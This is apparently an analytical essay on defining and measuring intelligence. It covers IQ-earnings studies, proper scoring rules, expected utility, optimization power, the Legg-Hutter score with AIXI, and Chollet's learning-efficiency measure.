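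Terviö called the difference a mystery. He suggested that Swedish records might count entrepreneurs' income differently, or that some of Sweden's future top earners hadn't tried very hard on the test. He then extended the work to Norway with Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg, using more than 350,000 men in each country. According to the abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024), Norway looks very much like Finland. Some high scorers earned very little, but hardly any of the lowest scorers were among the top earners.

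The results from two of the three countries are a fair reason to doubt that the plateau is general. But the disagreement is smaller than it looks, because in all three countries the top 1 per cent of earners score on average only about one standard deviation above ordinary earners. About one person in six is at least one standard deviation above the mean, so "extremely smart" seems too strong a description of top earners as a group. Marginal Revolution applies that phrase to top performers in virtually any field and takes the new paper as support.

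How much ability helps a person earn matters more than how able the top earners are for deciding whether better minds get better results. Terviö studied both questions. Men in the top 1 per cent on the Finnish cognitive test had wages in the top 1 per cent of all earners in only 11 per cent of the years he studied, though this is far above what chance would give. He also cites a Finnish finding that about 7 per cent of men with the highest scores for visual and spatial reasoning became inventors, compared with fewer than 1 per cent of those below the median.

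All these men took the test years before the researchers measured their earnings, so a high income can't have caused a high score. Something else could have caused both, such as a good school or educated parents. Some of the benefit of a high score also comes through qualifications, because universities select students using exams that resemble cognitive tests. When Adams and colleagues allowed for education, the link between chief executives' cognitive scores and their pay shrank by almost two-thirds.

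### Individuals and nations

The economist Garett Jones argues that test scores matter much more for nations than for individuals. Dwarkesh Patel summarises the argument on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, as part of his case that technical skill doesn't necessarily bring power. By his account, individual IQ correlates only modestly with income, while average national IQ correlates strongly with how well a country does. The proposed reason is that a person's intelligence also benefits others. People in a country with higher scores save more, cooperate better, and can organise projects too complex for any one person. Patel's example is Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine and died poor, though Britain gained a great deal from having many people like him.

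The mechanism is plausible, but a stronger correlation among nations than among individuals doesn't establish it. Illness, inheritance and other kinds of luck affect each person's income, but they mostly cancel out in an average over millions of people. National average scores could therefore correlate strongly with income even if nobody's intelligence helped anyone else. Better evidence for spillovers would be that an extra IQ point in the national average goes with a much larger rise in income than an extra point does for one person. Jones makes this argument as well, but wealth may be causing the scores, because rich countries can afford better schools, food and health care, all of which raise test scores. The conscription studies avoid this problem.

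The data on national IQ are also poor. The best-known collection comes from Richard Lynn and Tatu Vanhanen, whose 2002 book had no test results for more than half of its countries. They filled the gaps by averaging the figures for neighbouring countries. Many of the results they did have came from small, unrepresentative samples. Jelte Wicherts and colleagues later reviewed the African studies and found that Lynn and Vanhanen had left out many with higher scores. Jones also uses international school tests, which have much better samples but measure schooling as well as ability.

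Average test scores can change quickly even within one country. Finnish conscripts get a score from one to nine, with five meant to be average. Terviö reports an average of 5.05 for men born in 1962. The average had risen to 5.87 when the military reset the scale in 1996, a gain of about six IQ points in roughly fifteen years. A researcher who compared one country's results from 1980 with another's from 1995 could easily mistake a gap of that size for a lasting difference between the two populations. Spillovers may well be real, but national IQ figures are weak evidence of their size.

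### How little people differ

Everyone in these studies has a human brain, and nearly all can talk, read and count. An IQ of 70 and an IQ of 130 would be close together on any scale that also included chimpanzees. *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* points out that people would beat chimps, cows and fish on both the verbal and math sections of the SAT, though they don't beat chimps at everything.

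In this sense, all research on people suffers from restriction of range. If a population varied five times as much in ability as people do, and the same linear relationship between ability and success still held, the formula for correcting range restriction would turn a correlation of 0.27 into one of about 0.81. Ability would then explain most of the variation in success, even though each extra point of ability would add only as much to success as it does now.

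Nobody knows whether the relationship between test scores and earnings continues beyond the human range. Even within that range, its shape among the top tenth of earners seems to differ between Sweden and Finland. Traits may also combine differently in other kinds of mind. In Terviö's data, men's cognitive scores correlate at 0.41 with scores on a questionnaire covering traits such as self-confidence and motivation to lead, so knowing a man's test score makes it slightly easier to guess those traits. That correlation depends on how people are built and brought up, and a machine with the same test score may have none of those traits.

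## Prediction and steering, the two parts of a decision

In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares divide all the work of intelligence into prediction and steering. Prediction means assigning high probability to what happens, and steering means choosing actions that bring about the outcomes the agent prefers. When Rosa orders heaters for her shop, for example, she has to estimate how likely a cold winter is. She then has to choose an order that makes sense given that estimate, which she could do badly even if she got the weather right.

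Their example of prediction is the stock market. Today's price of Microsoft shares is a decent guide to tomorrow's, and anyone who could regularly predict much better than that would get rich very quickly. Their example of steering is the chess program Stockfish, which reaches checkmate whatever a human opponent tries. Both examples are narrow, whereas a shop manager has to predict and steer, usually together.

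The division is useful because we can check a prediction against the facts without knowing what the forecaster wanted, but we can judge steering only against a goal.

### Scoring a prediction

Suppose an event has an 80 per cent chance of happening, and a forecaster knows this. An obvious way to score her is by the probability she gave to whatever happened. If she honestly says 80 per cent, she earns 0.8 when the event happens and 0.2 when it doesn't, for an average of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. If she always says 100 per cent, she averages 0.80, so the rule pays her to exaggerate. (Yudkowsky and Soares give the honest average as 0.64, leaving out the 0.04 she earns when the event doesn't happen, but their conclusion survives the correction.)

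If the true chance is f and she states p, her average score is f × p + (1 − f) × (1 − p). This is a straight line in p, so her best answer is always either 0 or 100 per cent.

Under a proper scoring rule, a forecaster gets her best average score by stating the probability she believes. One such rule scores her by the logarithm of the probability she gave to what happened. If she gives probability p to events that happen a fraction f of the time, her average score is f × log p + (1 − f) × log(1 − p), which is highest when p equals f. Raising her forecast from 80 to 100 per cent improves her score a little when she is right, but a single miss brings an infinite penalty.

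The table gives her average score for an event with an 80 per cent chance. The logarithms are in base 2, so halving a probability lowers the score by one point.

| Stated probability | Raw probability | 1 minus squared error | Logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.75 | −1.00 |
| 80% (honest) | 0.68 | 0.84 | −0.72 |
| 90% | 0.74 | 0.83 | −0.79 |
| 99% | 0.79 | 0.80 | −1.34 |
| 100% | 0.80 | 0.80 | minus infinity |

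Squared error also rewards honesty here, and a set of teaching notes, *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026), lists it as proper alongside the logarithm. Yudkowsky prefers the logarithm because it gives the same total whether we count a sequence of events as one prediction or several, as he explains in an earlier essay, *Technical Explanation of Technical Explanation*. Suppose a light flashes green and then blue. The forecaster had given green 60 per cent, and blue 25 per cent if green came first, so she had given the sequence 15 per cent. Her logarithmic scores for the two flashes, −0.74 and −2, add up to −2.74, which is also her score for the sequence. Squared error lacks this property. Two 50 per cent predictions that both come true have squared errors of 0.25 each, or 0.5 in total, while a single 25 per cent prediction of the pair has a squared error of 0.5625.

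The logarithm has another advantage when there are more than two possible outcomes. Yudkowsky describes a squared-error rule that looks only at the bet on the winning colour, and suggests checking it for a light with two colours. The rule fails with three. If their true chances are 50, 30 and 20 per cent, a forecaster does best by claiming about 61, 35 and 3. The usual remedy adds up the squared errors for all the colours, including those that didn't flash. If the score may depend only on the probability given to what happened, the logarithm is the only proper rule. Shuford, Albert and Massengill proved this for smooth rules, and half a century later McCutcheon's *In Favor of Logarithmic Scoring* showed that the rule needn't be smooth. McCutcheon also remarks that the logarithm has caught on less than one might expect.

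According to *Scoring Rules*, every score on the forecasting site Metaculus is a type of log score. AI developers also use log scoring to train language models to predict text, rewarding them according to the logarithm of the probability they gave to the right word.

Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that there is, roughly speaking, "only one really good way" to evaluate predictions, which seems a little too strong. Every proper scoring rule ranks the correct probabilities first, but two proper rules can rank forecasters differently when neither forecaster's probabilities are correct. In the table, a forecaster who says 99 per cent does better than one who says 50 per cent on squared error, but worse on the logarithmic score. Which forecaster is better depends on how much we mind an occasional very confident mistake.

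### A bet on rain

Suppose a bet pays £10 if it rains tomorrow and costs £5 if it doesn't, and the chance of rain is 30 per cent. Betting loses £0.50 on average (0.3 × £10 − 0.7 × £5 = −£0.50) and abstaining loses nothing, so someone who only wants money should abstain.

Now suppose she has a forecast that is right on 90 per cent of wet days and 90 per cent of dry days, and she bets only when it predicts rain. In a hundred days, she wins £10 on 27 of the 30 wet days and loses £5 on 7 of the 70 dry days, so the chance to bet is now worth £2.35 a day. With a perfect forecast, she would win on all 30 wet days and never lose, so the chance would be worth £3 a day.

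Better prediction helps only if it changes what she does, so a forecast that was right only 53 per cent of the time in each case would be worth nothing to her. Even after it predicted rain, the chance of rain would still be below one in three, where the bet breaks even, so she would abstain anyway. A forecaster who says "dry" every day is right 70 per cent of the time, but would not change her decision either.

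Good prediction can also be wasted. Someone who has the perfect forecast but bets every day regardless of it loses 50p a day on average, entirely because of bad steering.

To include people who care about more than money, decision theorists replace pounds with utility, a number for how much the agent wants each outcome. The expected utility of an action is the utility of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability given that action, all added together:

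EU(action) = Σ P(outcome | action) × u(outcome)

When the 90 per cent forecast predicts rain, the chance of rain is 27 in 34, or about 79 per cent. For someone who cares only about the money, betting then has an expected utility of about 6.9. For someone who needs his last £5 for the bus home and counts losing it as −50, the expected utility is about −2.4, so he should refuse. Both trust the forecast and steer well, but they choose differently because losing the £5 matters more to the second person.

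Someone watching him refuse couldn't tell whether he minds losing £5 or distrusts the forecast. The same problem comes up in experiments. In *Technical Explanation of Technical Explanation*, Yudkowsky describes a 1966 study by Tversky and Edwards, who asked people to guess the colours of a random series of cards, 70 per cent of them blue. Even when people earned a nickel for each correct guess, they guessed blue only about 76 per cent of the time. At that rate they would be right about 60 per cent of the time, while always guessing blue would have made them right about 70 per cent of the time. The guesses alone don't show whether the mistake was in prediction or in steering. The psychologist Robyn Dawes thought they couldn't believe the series was unpredictable, which would be a mistake in prediction. Yudkowsky suspects they didn't think of guessing blue every time, which would be a mistake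 in steering.

### What the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem proves

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out when an agent's choices fit the formula for expected utility. They considered an agent choosing between gambles with known probabilities, and made four assumptions about its preferences:

- **Completeness:** for any two gambles, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
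- **Transitivity:** if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- **Continuity:** if it prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to it as B.
- **Independence:** if it prefers A to B, it also prefers a gamble that gives A or C to one that gives B or C with the same chances.

If all four hold, there is a utility function such that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. The function is unique except for its zero point and its unit, like a temperature scale.

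Yudkowsky and Soares summarise the result as saying, roughly, that an agent that pursues some outcomes over others is either inefficient or well described by probabilistic beliefs plus a utility function. They call an agent inefficient if it wastes something it values. For example, someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a penny for each swap and end up where she started, three pence poorer. They also use Aesop's fox, who jumps for some grapes, can't reach them, and decides that they were probably sour, letting a failure at steering distort his prediction. If he later refuses to pay a rabbit a tiny fee to fetch them, he either wasted the jump or missed some cheap grapes.

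But the theorem takes the probabilities as given, so it doesn't show that an agent has beliefs. The statistician Leonard Savage later derived both probabilities and utilities from preferences, using stronger assumptions.

The theorem also doesn't prove that any real mind meets its four conditions. The economist Maurice Allais found a case where many people don't. They prefer a guaranteed $1 million to a gamble with an 89 per cent chance of $1 million, a 10 per cent chance of $5 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Yet they also prefer a 10 per cent chance of $5 million to an 11 per cent chance of $1 million. No utility function fits both choices. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that no finite mind is perfectly efficient, and claim only that a mind which does a difficult task very well is in some sense both predicting and steering.

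Even when the theorem applies, the utility function is a description of the agent's choices, and there may be nothing like it inside the agent's head. Such a description can also be too easy to find. According to a footnote, no "simple, time-independent" utility function fits the fox, but a complicated one would, such as that of a fox who wants grapes only until he first fails to get them. To call his behaviour inefficient, we need some independent idea of what he could reasonably want.

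### Why good predictors agree and good steerers may not

Two skilled predictors with the same information should make similar predictions, because both have to match the same world. If a webcam points at the sky, any system that gets good at predicting the next picture will expect blue, grey or black. This argument doesn't depend on logarithmic scoring. *Proper Scoring Rules* includes an exercise showing that a forecaster who knows the true probabilities will beat one who doesn't in the long run under any proper rule.

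Agents who make the same predictions can still have different goals. Generals on opposite sides of a war may agree about exactly when the river will flood, and each will hope it catches the other's army on the bank. In the formula for expected utility, the facts constrain the probabilities, but the utility function u can be anything. Some steering skills are useful whatever the goal, and Yudkowsky and Soares point out that you can teach people to drive without knowing where they want to go. Their argument about the dangers of AI relies on the choice of goals, since training can make a system more capable without giving it the goals its makers wanted.

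Agreement between predictors also has limits. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (Dominitz and Manski, 2025) discusses questions that more data of the same kind can't answer. In one American poll from May 2024, 54.4 per cent of those who replied supported Donald Trump, but fewer than 1.4 per cent of the people contacted had replied. If we assume nothing about the rest, his true support could have been anywhere from 0.7 to 99.4 per cent. A poll a hundred times larger with the same response rate would not narrow that range. Two excellent forecasters could disagree about the same poll because they made different assumptions about the people who didn't reply.

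Unlike election forecasts, many of the predictions that decisions rely on can never be checked against a result. To choose between two treatments, a doctor needs to know what would happen under each, but she will see only the result of the one she picks. Economists call the other result a counterfactual outcome. We can't use a scoring rule on her prediction of it, because there is no observed result to compare it with. This is a serious gap in the claim that we can score predictions objectively, since steering requires predicting what would happen under each option.

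### How prediction and steering depend on each other

Doctors can partly fill the gap by running an experiment. If they assign treatments at random and the patients stick to them, each group shows roughly what would have happened to the other. But somebody has to design and run the experiment, which is why Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence couldn't be purely a predictor. A physicist who wants better predictions has to steer even when deciding what to think about next, and she may have to steer again if she finds, halfway through building her apparatus, that she needs stronger magnets.

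This applies mainly to predictions that need new evidence or new ideas. A weather program can turn today's measurements into tomorrow's forecast without choosing anything, although meteorologists had to decide what to measure and how to write the program.

Steering also needs prediction, though the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that an agent could behave intelligently without an internal model, just by reacting to what it perceives. He held that the world is its own best model. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a result against this view for a simplified setting. The agent's world has a finite number of states, and the chances of moving between them never change. The agent can always see which state it is in and can get from any state to any other. It receives goals with up to n steps in sequence, and its chance of achieving each goal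 is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

From the choices of such an agent, an observer can work out how its world behaves. The method is to offer it either-or goals and see which alternative it pursues. We might let a robot repeat an action many times, and reward it if the action works at most 20 times or, alternatively, if it works more than 20 times. By changing the number and watching where the robot switches, we learn how often it acts as if the action will work. If P is the true probability of a particular result, the error in this estimate is at most

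√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

If the chance being estimated is 30 per cent, the goals have 101 steps and δ = 0.1, the estimate is within about seven percentage points of the actual chance. The longer the goals an agent can handle, the more accurate its implicit predictions have to be.

This supports the division into prediction and steering more directly than the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem does. Richens and colleagues assume only that the agent is competent, and note that current AI agents don't satisfy the usual axioms of rationality. But if an agent pursues only immediate results, even perfect choices reveal nothing useful about the probabilities, because the agent needs to know which action is best but not how likely that action is to work. An agent can also do well while being badly wrong about rare events.

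*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their surroundings, and to less general agents. Neither proof shows that the agent has a separate part for making predictions. The term "world model" is also used loosely. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) describes its use for video generators and learned simulators as well as predictive models. Richens and colleagues mean only that the agent's behaviour contains enough information to estimate the probabilities.

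### A rival that puts prediction first

In *On the universal definition of intelligence*, Joseph Chen chooses between definitions using four criteria from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. A good scientific definition should stay close to the everyday meaning, be exact, lead to useful laws and measurements, and be as simple as the other three allow. It may depart from ordinary usage if that makes it more useful, as it did when zoologists stopped counting whales as fish.

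By these criteria, Chen rates prediction highly because it is simple, easy to test, and explains how an agent achieves its goals as well as whether it does. But Chen decides that prediction isn't enough. If two people expect rain and only one takes an umbrella, they are equally intelligent under a definition based on prediction. A weather forecasting system would also be intelligent under that definition, which most people would reject. Chen's final definition of intelligence is therefore the ability "to predict the future accurately and to benefit from that prediction".

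Effective decision-making is much closer to prediction and steering than to prediction alone. Steering includes thinking of possible actions and judging how good their results would be. In one of Chen's examples, two people foresee a good olive harvest. One uses less oil now and waits for the price to fall, while the other reserves olive presses and makes a fortune renting them out when everybody needs one. Chen also suggests testing a laundry robot by asking it when to hang the clothes out and when to bring them in, which tests its predictions, and then checking how wet the clothes are at the end.

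Chen's definition usefully makes explicit that the benefit must come from the prediction, so someone who gets rich by accident gets no credit. Chen wants fair tests to give everyone the same information, but the olive example also needs the fixed-resources test, because reserving the presses took money.

### A rival that starts from the list of possibilities

Dominitz and Manski put intelligence at an earlier stage, before anyone assigns a probability. In decision theory, an agent has a set of possible actions, a list of states the world might be in (the state space), and a welfare function, w(c, s), which gives the value of action c in state s. The theory takes the agent's preferences as given, so Dominitz and Manski agree that an agent may have any goals.

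An agent should first discard any action that is never better than some alternative and sometimes worse. There is no agreed best way to choose among the rest. One method is to maximise expected utility. If the agent has no credible probabilities, it can use maximin, which picks the action with the best worst case:

max over c of [ min over s of w(c, s) ]

It can also use minimax regret. The regret of an action in a given state is how much worse it does there than the best action for that state, and the agent picks the action whose largest regret is smallest:

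min over c of [ max over s of ( max over d of w(d, s) − w(c, s) ) ]

These methods give different answers for the bet on rain. Maximin favours abstaining, because the worst result of betting is a £5 loss and the worst result of abstaining is £0. Minimax regret favours betting, because the largest possible regret is £5 from betting and £10 from abstaining. With a 30 per cent chance of rain, expected utility favours abstaining. Dominitz and Manski don't call any of these methods more intelligent than the others.

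They also don't count calculating the answer quickly as intelligence, since an abacus can do that. For them, intelligence is the general ability to specify a realistic state space. A person who is wrongly certain that it will stay dry has left out the state in which it rains, and will never consider betting. A person who takes seriously some far-fetched way of losing £1,000 will abstain under both maximin and minimax regret. They admit that "realistic" is vague, so part of the difficulty of defining "intelligence" becomes the difficulty of defining "realistic".

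Making a good list of possibilities can count as part of prediction. If a forecaster is sure that a light can flash only red, green or blue, and it flashes yellow, her logarithmic score is minus infinity. But scoring penalizes an omission only if the omitted possibility is later observed. It can't penalize a bad assumption about people who never answer a poll, or about a treatment that a patient never received, so Dominitz and Manski have found a kind of good judgement that scoring largely misses.

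Their account is also narrower than the broad definition because it takes the possible actions as given, so it leaves out Rosa's phone call to her supplier. The division into prediction and steering fits her case better, since steering includes finding new options.

Dominitz and Manski also doubt that machine learning, on its current path, will produce machines that choose credible assumptions about missing data better than people do. They base this on published research, in which programmers usually assume that missing cases resemble similar observed ones. That is reasonable evidence about standard methods for handling missing data, but they didn't give an AI system the 2024 poll and compare its assumptions with those of human experts.

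## Putting a number on general intelligence

The fixed-resources test shows which of two managers decides better, but not by how much. Some claims about superintelligence depend on measuring the amount of intelligence. The philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel point out in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that intelligence can't grow exponentially unless we can put it on the vertical axis of a graph.

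Yudkowsky proposed measuring how rare an agent's results are. Legg and Hutter average an agent's success over every environment that a computer could simulate, and the AI researcher François Chollet measures how little an agent needs in order to learn something new.

### Optimization power

In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Yudkowsky starts with everything that could happen, ranked from what the agent wants most to what it wants least. He counts the outcomes that are at least as good for the agent as the one it got, and compares that count with the total:

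optimization power = log₂(possible outcomes ÷ outcomes at least as good as the actual one)

Suppose 1,024 outcomes are equally likely when nobody interferes, and the agent gets the fourth best. Four outcomes are at least that good, so its optimization power is log₂(1024/4) = 8 bits. Getting the second best would be 9 bits and the best 10, because each extra bit halves the number of outcomes that are at least as good. If the outcomes aren't equally likely, we use probabilities instead of counts, and 8 bits means that a result at least this good had a 1 in 256 chance of happening without interference.

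The formula uses a ranking rather than utilities because utilities have no fixed zero or unit, so they can't be used to compare agents with different goals. But a ranking leaves out how much better one outcome is than another. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) gives the example of an agent that gets the second best of three outcomes. The agent scores log₂(3/2), or about 0.58 bits, whether that outcome is almost as good as the best or barely better than the worst. One possible fix is to measure each outcome's utility relative to the worst possible outcome, but then anyone could lower an agent's score by adding a disastrous outcome that has no chance of happening.

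We also have to know what the agent wants. Any particular sequence of 30 coin flips has about one chance in a billion, so a mind that wanted exactly that sequence would score 30 bits when it came up. Yudkowsky answers that we should assume such a mind only if doing so shortens our description of events. Describing a mind that wanted 30 random-looking flips takes at least as long as listing the flips.

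Readers of *Measuring Optimization Power* found stranger cases. One pointed out that an AI that wants only to stop a coin from landing heads can never score more than 1 bit, even if it vaporises the coin and then searches the universe to make sure it wasn't tricked. Another compared two ways of filling a file with ten million binary digits. Only two possible files have no identical neighbouring digits, so producing one of them is worth 9,999,999 bits. Many more files encode a nice-sounding song, so producing a song is worth less, though most people would find it much harder. Yudkowsky replied that the first task seems easy only because we immediately think of a short program that does it, and that a mind trying files at random would find it harder than the song. His reply is a reasonable defence of the formula as a measure of results, but it confirms that the formula doesn't measure how an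 agent found them.

This measure also ignores what the agent started with. Suppose a city has 1,024 flats, and two people rank them in the same order. An heir inherits the fourth-best flat, moves in, and scores log₂(1024/4) = 8 bits. A nurse can afford only 128 of the flats. She spends a month viewing them and buys the best, which is the 64th best in the city, and scores log₂(1024/64) = 4 bits. The heir is credited with twice the nurse's optimization power without having made a decision.

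One reader imagined a village idiot who learns the password to an enormous abandoned bank account. He now has far more optimization power than Einstein, but nobody would call him more intelligent.

Yudkowsky defined intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", not as the number of bits alone. "Cross-domain" excludes bees, which build hives but not dams, and beavers, which do the reverse. A person can watch both and build a dam with a honeycomb structure. "Efficient" excludes results that come from extra money, time or computing. But Yudkowsky conceded to Robin Hanson that nobody can simply divide the bits by the resources.

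*Towards Measures of Optimisation* compares the result with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing or taken some default action. The heir would have owned his flat anyway, so he gets 0 bits. If the nurse's default is a random flat that she can afford, she gets log₂(128) = 7 bits. This measure is close to the fixed-resources test and gives a much more sensible answer.

Somebody still has to choose the default, and a reader of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* thought this was basically the entire problem. Getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert. To assign more bits to getting one in the desert, we must already know how likely a taco is in each place, which is most of what we wanted to learn from the measure.

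### The Legg-Hutter score

Legg and Hutter remove the heir's advantage by starting every agent from the same position in the same environments. After each action, the agent receives a reward, a number indicating how well things are going, and it aims to collect as much reward as it can. In one of their examples, the agent repeatedly guesses how many heads two coins will show. If the coins are fair, it should always guess one, which is right half the time. If they are biased, a good agent notices after a few rounds and changes its guess.

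An agent's result in an environment is the total reward it can expect there. Legg and Hutter use only environments where this total can't exceed 1, so every result lies between 0 and 1. They include every such environment that a computer could simulate. The real world may be one of them, since they see no evidence that the laws of physics rule out simulating it.

There are infinitely many such environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight, citing Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. IQ tests rely on this principle too. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, but the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for k = 1 to 4, and gives 58 for k = 5. A test-taker who answered 58 would be marked wrong, even though the formula fits all the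 evidence.

The Legg-Hutter score of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over all the environments μ, and V(π, μ) is the agent's expected reward in μ. K(μ) measures the complexity of the environment as the length, in bits, of the shortest program that simulates it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a very short program can print it. A trillion random digits need a program about as long as the digits themselves. Each extra bit in the program halves the environment's weight.

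The score is based on an agent's average result, so a lucky escape doesn't count for much. Legg and Hutter describe a game in which a man points to one $10 note after another and asks "Yes or no?" The player gets the note each time she says yes, but if she says yes to the thirteenth, he will shoot her. Saying yes is still the intelligent choice given what she knows, and a less intelligent player who misses the pattern might say no and survive. The program for this game should be a little longer than the program for the same game without the shooting, so the harmless game carries more weight in the average.

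An example with only three environments, A, B and C, shows how the weights work. A specialist gets full marks in A and does badly in the others, while a generalist does fairly well in all three.

| | Reward in A | Reward in B | Reward in C | Score if K = 1, 2, 3 | Score if K = 1, 3, 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.575 | 0.5375 |
| Generalist | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.6125 | 0.48125 |

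If the shortest programs for A, B and C are 1, 2 and 3 bits long, the weights are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The specialist scores 0.5 × 1.0 + 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.125 × 0.2 = 0.575, and the generalist wins with 0.875 × 0.7 = 0.6125. If the programs for B and C are each one bit longer, their weights fall to 1/8 and 1/16, and the specialist wins even though neither agent has changed.

### AIXI and the choice of language

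The length of a program depends on the programming language, which in this field is usually defined by a simple theoretical computer called the reference machine. A program that simulates chess can be very short in a language with a built-in chess command, but has to be long in most others. The two right-hand columns of the table could therefore describe the same three environments in two different languages.

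A program written for one machine will run on another with a translator in front of it, so changing the language changes K by at most the length of the translator. That length is fixed, but the score uses K as an exponent, so a 100-bit translator can change an environment's weight by a factor of 2<sup>100</sup>.

For pure prediction, a limit of this kind is good enough. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes a forecaster that gives more weight to simpler hypotheses. On any sequence that follows a computable rule, it makes a limited number of mistakes, and a change of language adds at most a fixed number. The forecaster can correct itself because it sees the next item whatever it predicted, but an agent that never tries an action doesn't find out what the action would have done.

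Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how badly this can affect AIXI, a theoretical agent Hutter had defined some years earlier. AIXI considers every program that could be producing its perceptions and gives shorter programs more weight. It discards the programs that contradict what it has perceived and chooses the action with the highest expected reward according to the rest. By definition, AIXI gets the highest possible Legg-Hutter score if the score and AIXI use the same reference machine.

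Leike and Hutter constructed a machine with a short program for an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows some fixed routine, but never gives any reward again if the agent departs from it. An AIXI built on this machine sticks to the routine unless it expects the routine to earn almost nothing. While it sticks to the routine, it never finds out whether departing would really end its rewards. If the task is to predict binary digits and the routine gets only every third digit right, this AIXI will do worse than random guessing.

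An AIXI built on one machine can therefore score close to the minimum when we measure it with another. We can also lower AIXI's score without changing AIXI, by choosing a reference machine that puts 99 per cent of the weight on an environment where AIXI's first action leads to zero reward for ever and any other action leads to full reward. AIXI then scores at most 0.01, and any agent that takes a different first action scores at least 0.99. Leike and Hutter also prove that for any agent a computer could run, including one that does nothing, some reference machine gives it a score very close to the maximum.

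A defender of the score could argue that nobody would choose such peculiar machines, and Leike and Hutter agree that they are unnatural, but it is hard to say what a natural machine would be. Markus Müller looked at how easily machines simulate one another, hoping that some would stand out, but the calculation has no solution. Another suggestion is to allow only machines with short translators to and from some standard machine, but then we have to choose the standard.

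Requiring short translators might not exclude the bad cases. Suppose AIXI abandons its routine only if it expects to earn less than a thousandth of the maximum reward. By Leike and Hutter's figures, the peculiar machine needs about 10 extra bits to run ordinary programs. The translator in the other direction is longer for more complex routines, but "do nothing" is about as simple as a routine can be, so that translator could also be short.

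Hibbard (2008) had already shown that the score is biased unless we restrict the choice of machine. He also proved a "no free lunch" result for a finite version of the score. Such results show, roughly, that all agents do equally well on average if we favour no environment over any other. A useful score therefore has to favour some environments, and somebody has to justify the choice.

Dominitz and Manski welcome Legg and Hutter's link between intelligence and decisions in many environments, but reject their appeal to Occam's razor. Applying the razor to Dominitz and Manski's American election poll could mislead, because the simplest assumption, that people who didn't reply would vote like those who did, may be false.

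Even if everyone agreed on a reference machine, nobody could calculate the score exactly. We must rule out every shorter program to be sure that a program is the shortest one that does a job. Some of those shorter programs will still be running when we check, and Alan Turing proved that no general method can tell whether a running program will ever stop. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, describe the measure as only asymptotically computable, which means that more computing can bring us closer to the answer but we never finish. They accept that this makes it hard to build a practical test.

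AIXI isn't computable either, and being the best agent on average over all environments wouldn't make it the best one on Earth. In his book *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Hibbard points out that agents that start with a lot of knowledge about the Earth would do better here, and says he would not want to ride in a self-driving car operated by AIXI.

The score also doesn't account for how much computing an agent uses. Leike and Hutter note that an agent could do nearly as well as AIXI by using a long enough table of what AIXI would do in every situation that could come up within a fixed number of steps. The table would be absurdly large, but the score has no penalty for size. Legg and Hutter's measure handles the case of the heir's flat well, but it can give a high score to a program that needs more computing than the world contains.

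For these reasons the score is more useful as a definition than as a test. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) uses it this way, treating AIXI's kind of intelligence as the theoretical end point of AI progress.

### Measuring how fast an agent learns

Chollet objects to measuring intelligence by achievement at all. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argues that developers can buy almost any level of skill at a task, either by programming the solution in or by training a system on enough examples. The result tells us how good the developers are, or how much data they had. He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Leaving out some averaging, his formula for a single task is

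efficiency = skill reached × generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

Generalization difficulty is the share of the solution that the system couldn't have got from its training examples alone. Priors are the share of the solution that the system started with, and experience is the amount of relevant information it takes in while learning. Chollet averages the result over many tasks and possible courses of training, weighting some tasks more than others.

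Suppose three programs reach a skill of 0.8 at a new card game, so a tournament would rank them equal, and the generalization difficulty is 0.5. The first starts with priors of 0.1 and needs 0.1 of experience, so its efficiency is (0.8 × 0.5) ÷ (0.1 + 0.1) = 2. The second has the same priors but needs 0.7 of experience, so its efficiency is 0.4 ÷ 0.8 = 0.5. The third program's developers built in nearly everything it needed, so it has priors of 0.9, needs no experience, and has an efficiency of 0.4 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.44.

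Psychologists have had similar ideas. Legg and Hutter quote Herbert Woodrow's definition of intelligence as "the capacity to acquire capacity". They point out that most standard intelligence tests are static, meaning they test what a person can do now, so someone who learns quickly but had little schooling may do badly on them. In a dynamic test, the tester sets a series of problems, gives feedback after each attempt, and watches how the person adapts. This takes a psychologist a lot of time, but a computer can easily give the test when the test-taker is a machine.

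Legg and Hutter think the disagreement is about time. A child learns faster than an adult but makes mistakes that the adult would avoid, so the child may be more intelligent over ten years but less intelligent if we need a decision this afternoon. In their example, one agent quickly finds a way to earn a reward of 0.9 in every round. A second agent spends 80 rounds exploring, earning 0.2 in each, and then earns 1.0 every time. After 100 rounds, the first has earned 90 and the second 36, but the second overtakes it after 640 rounds. The Legg-Hutter score counts fast learning, since slow learners lose reward while they learn, but it doesn't separate learning from what an agent already knew.

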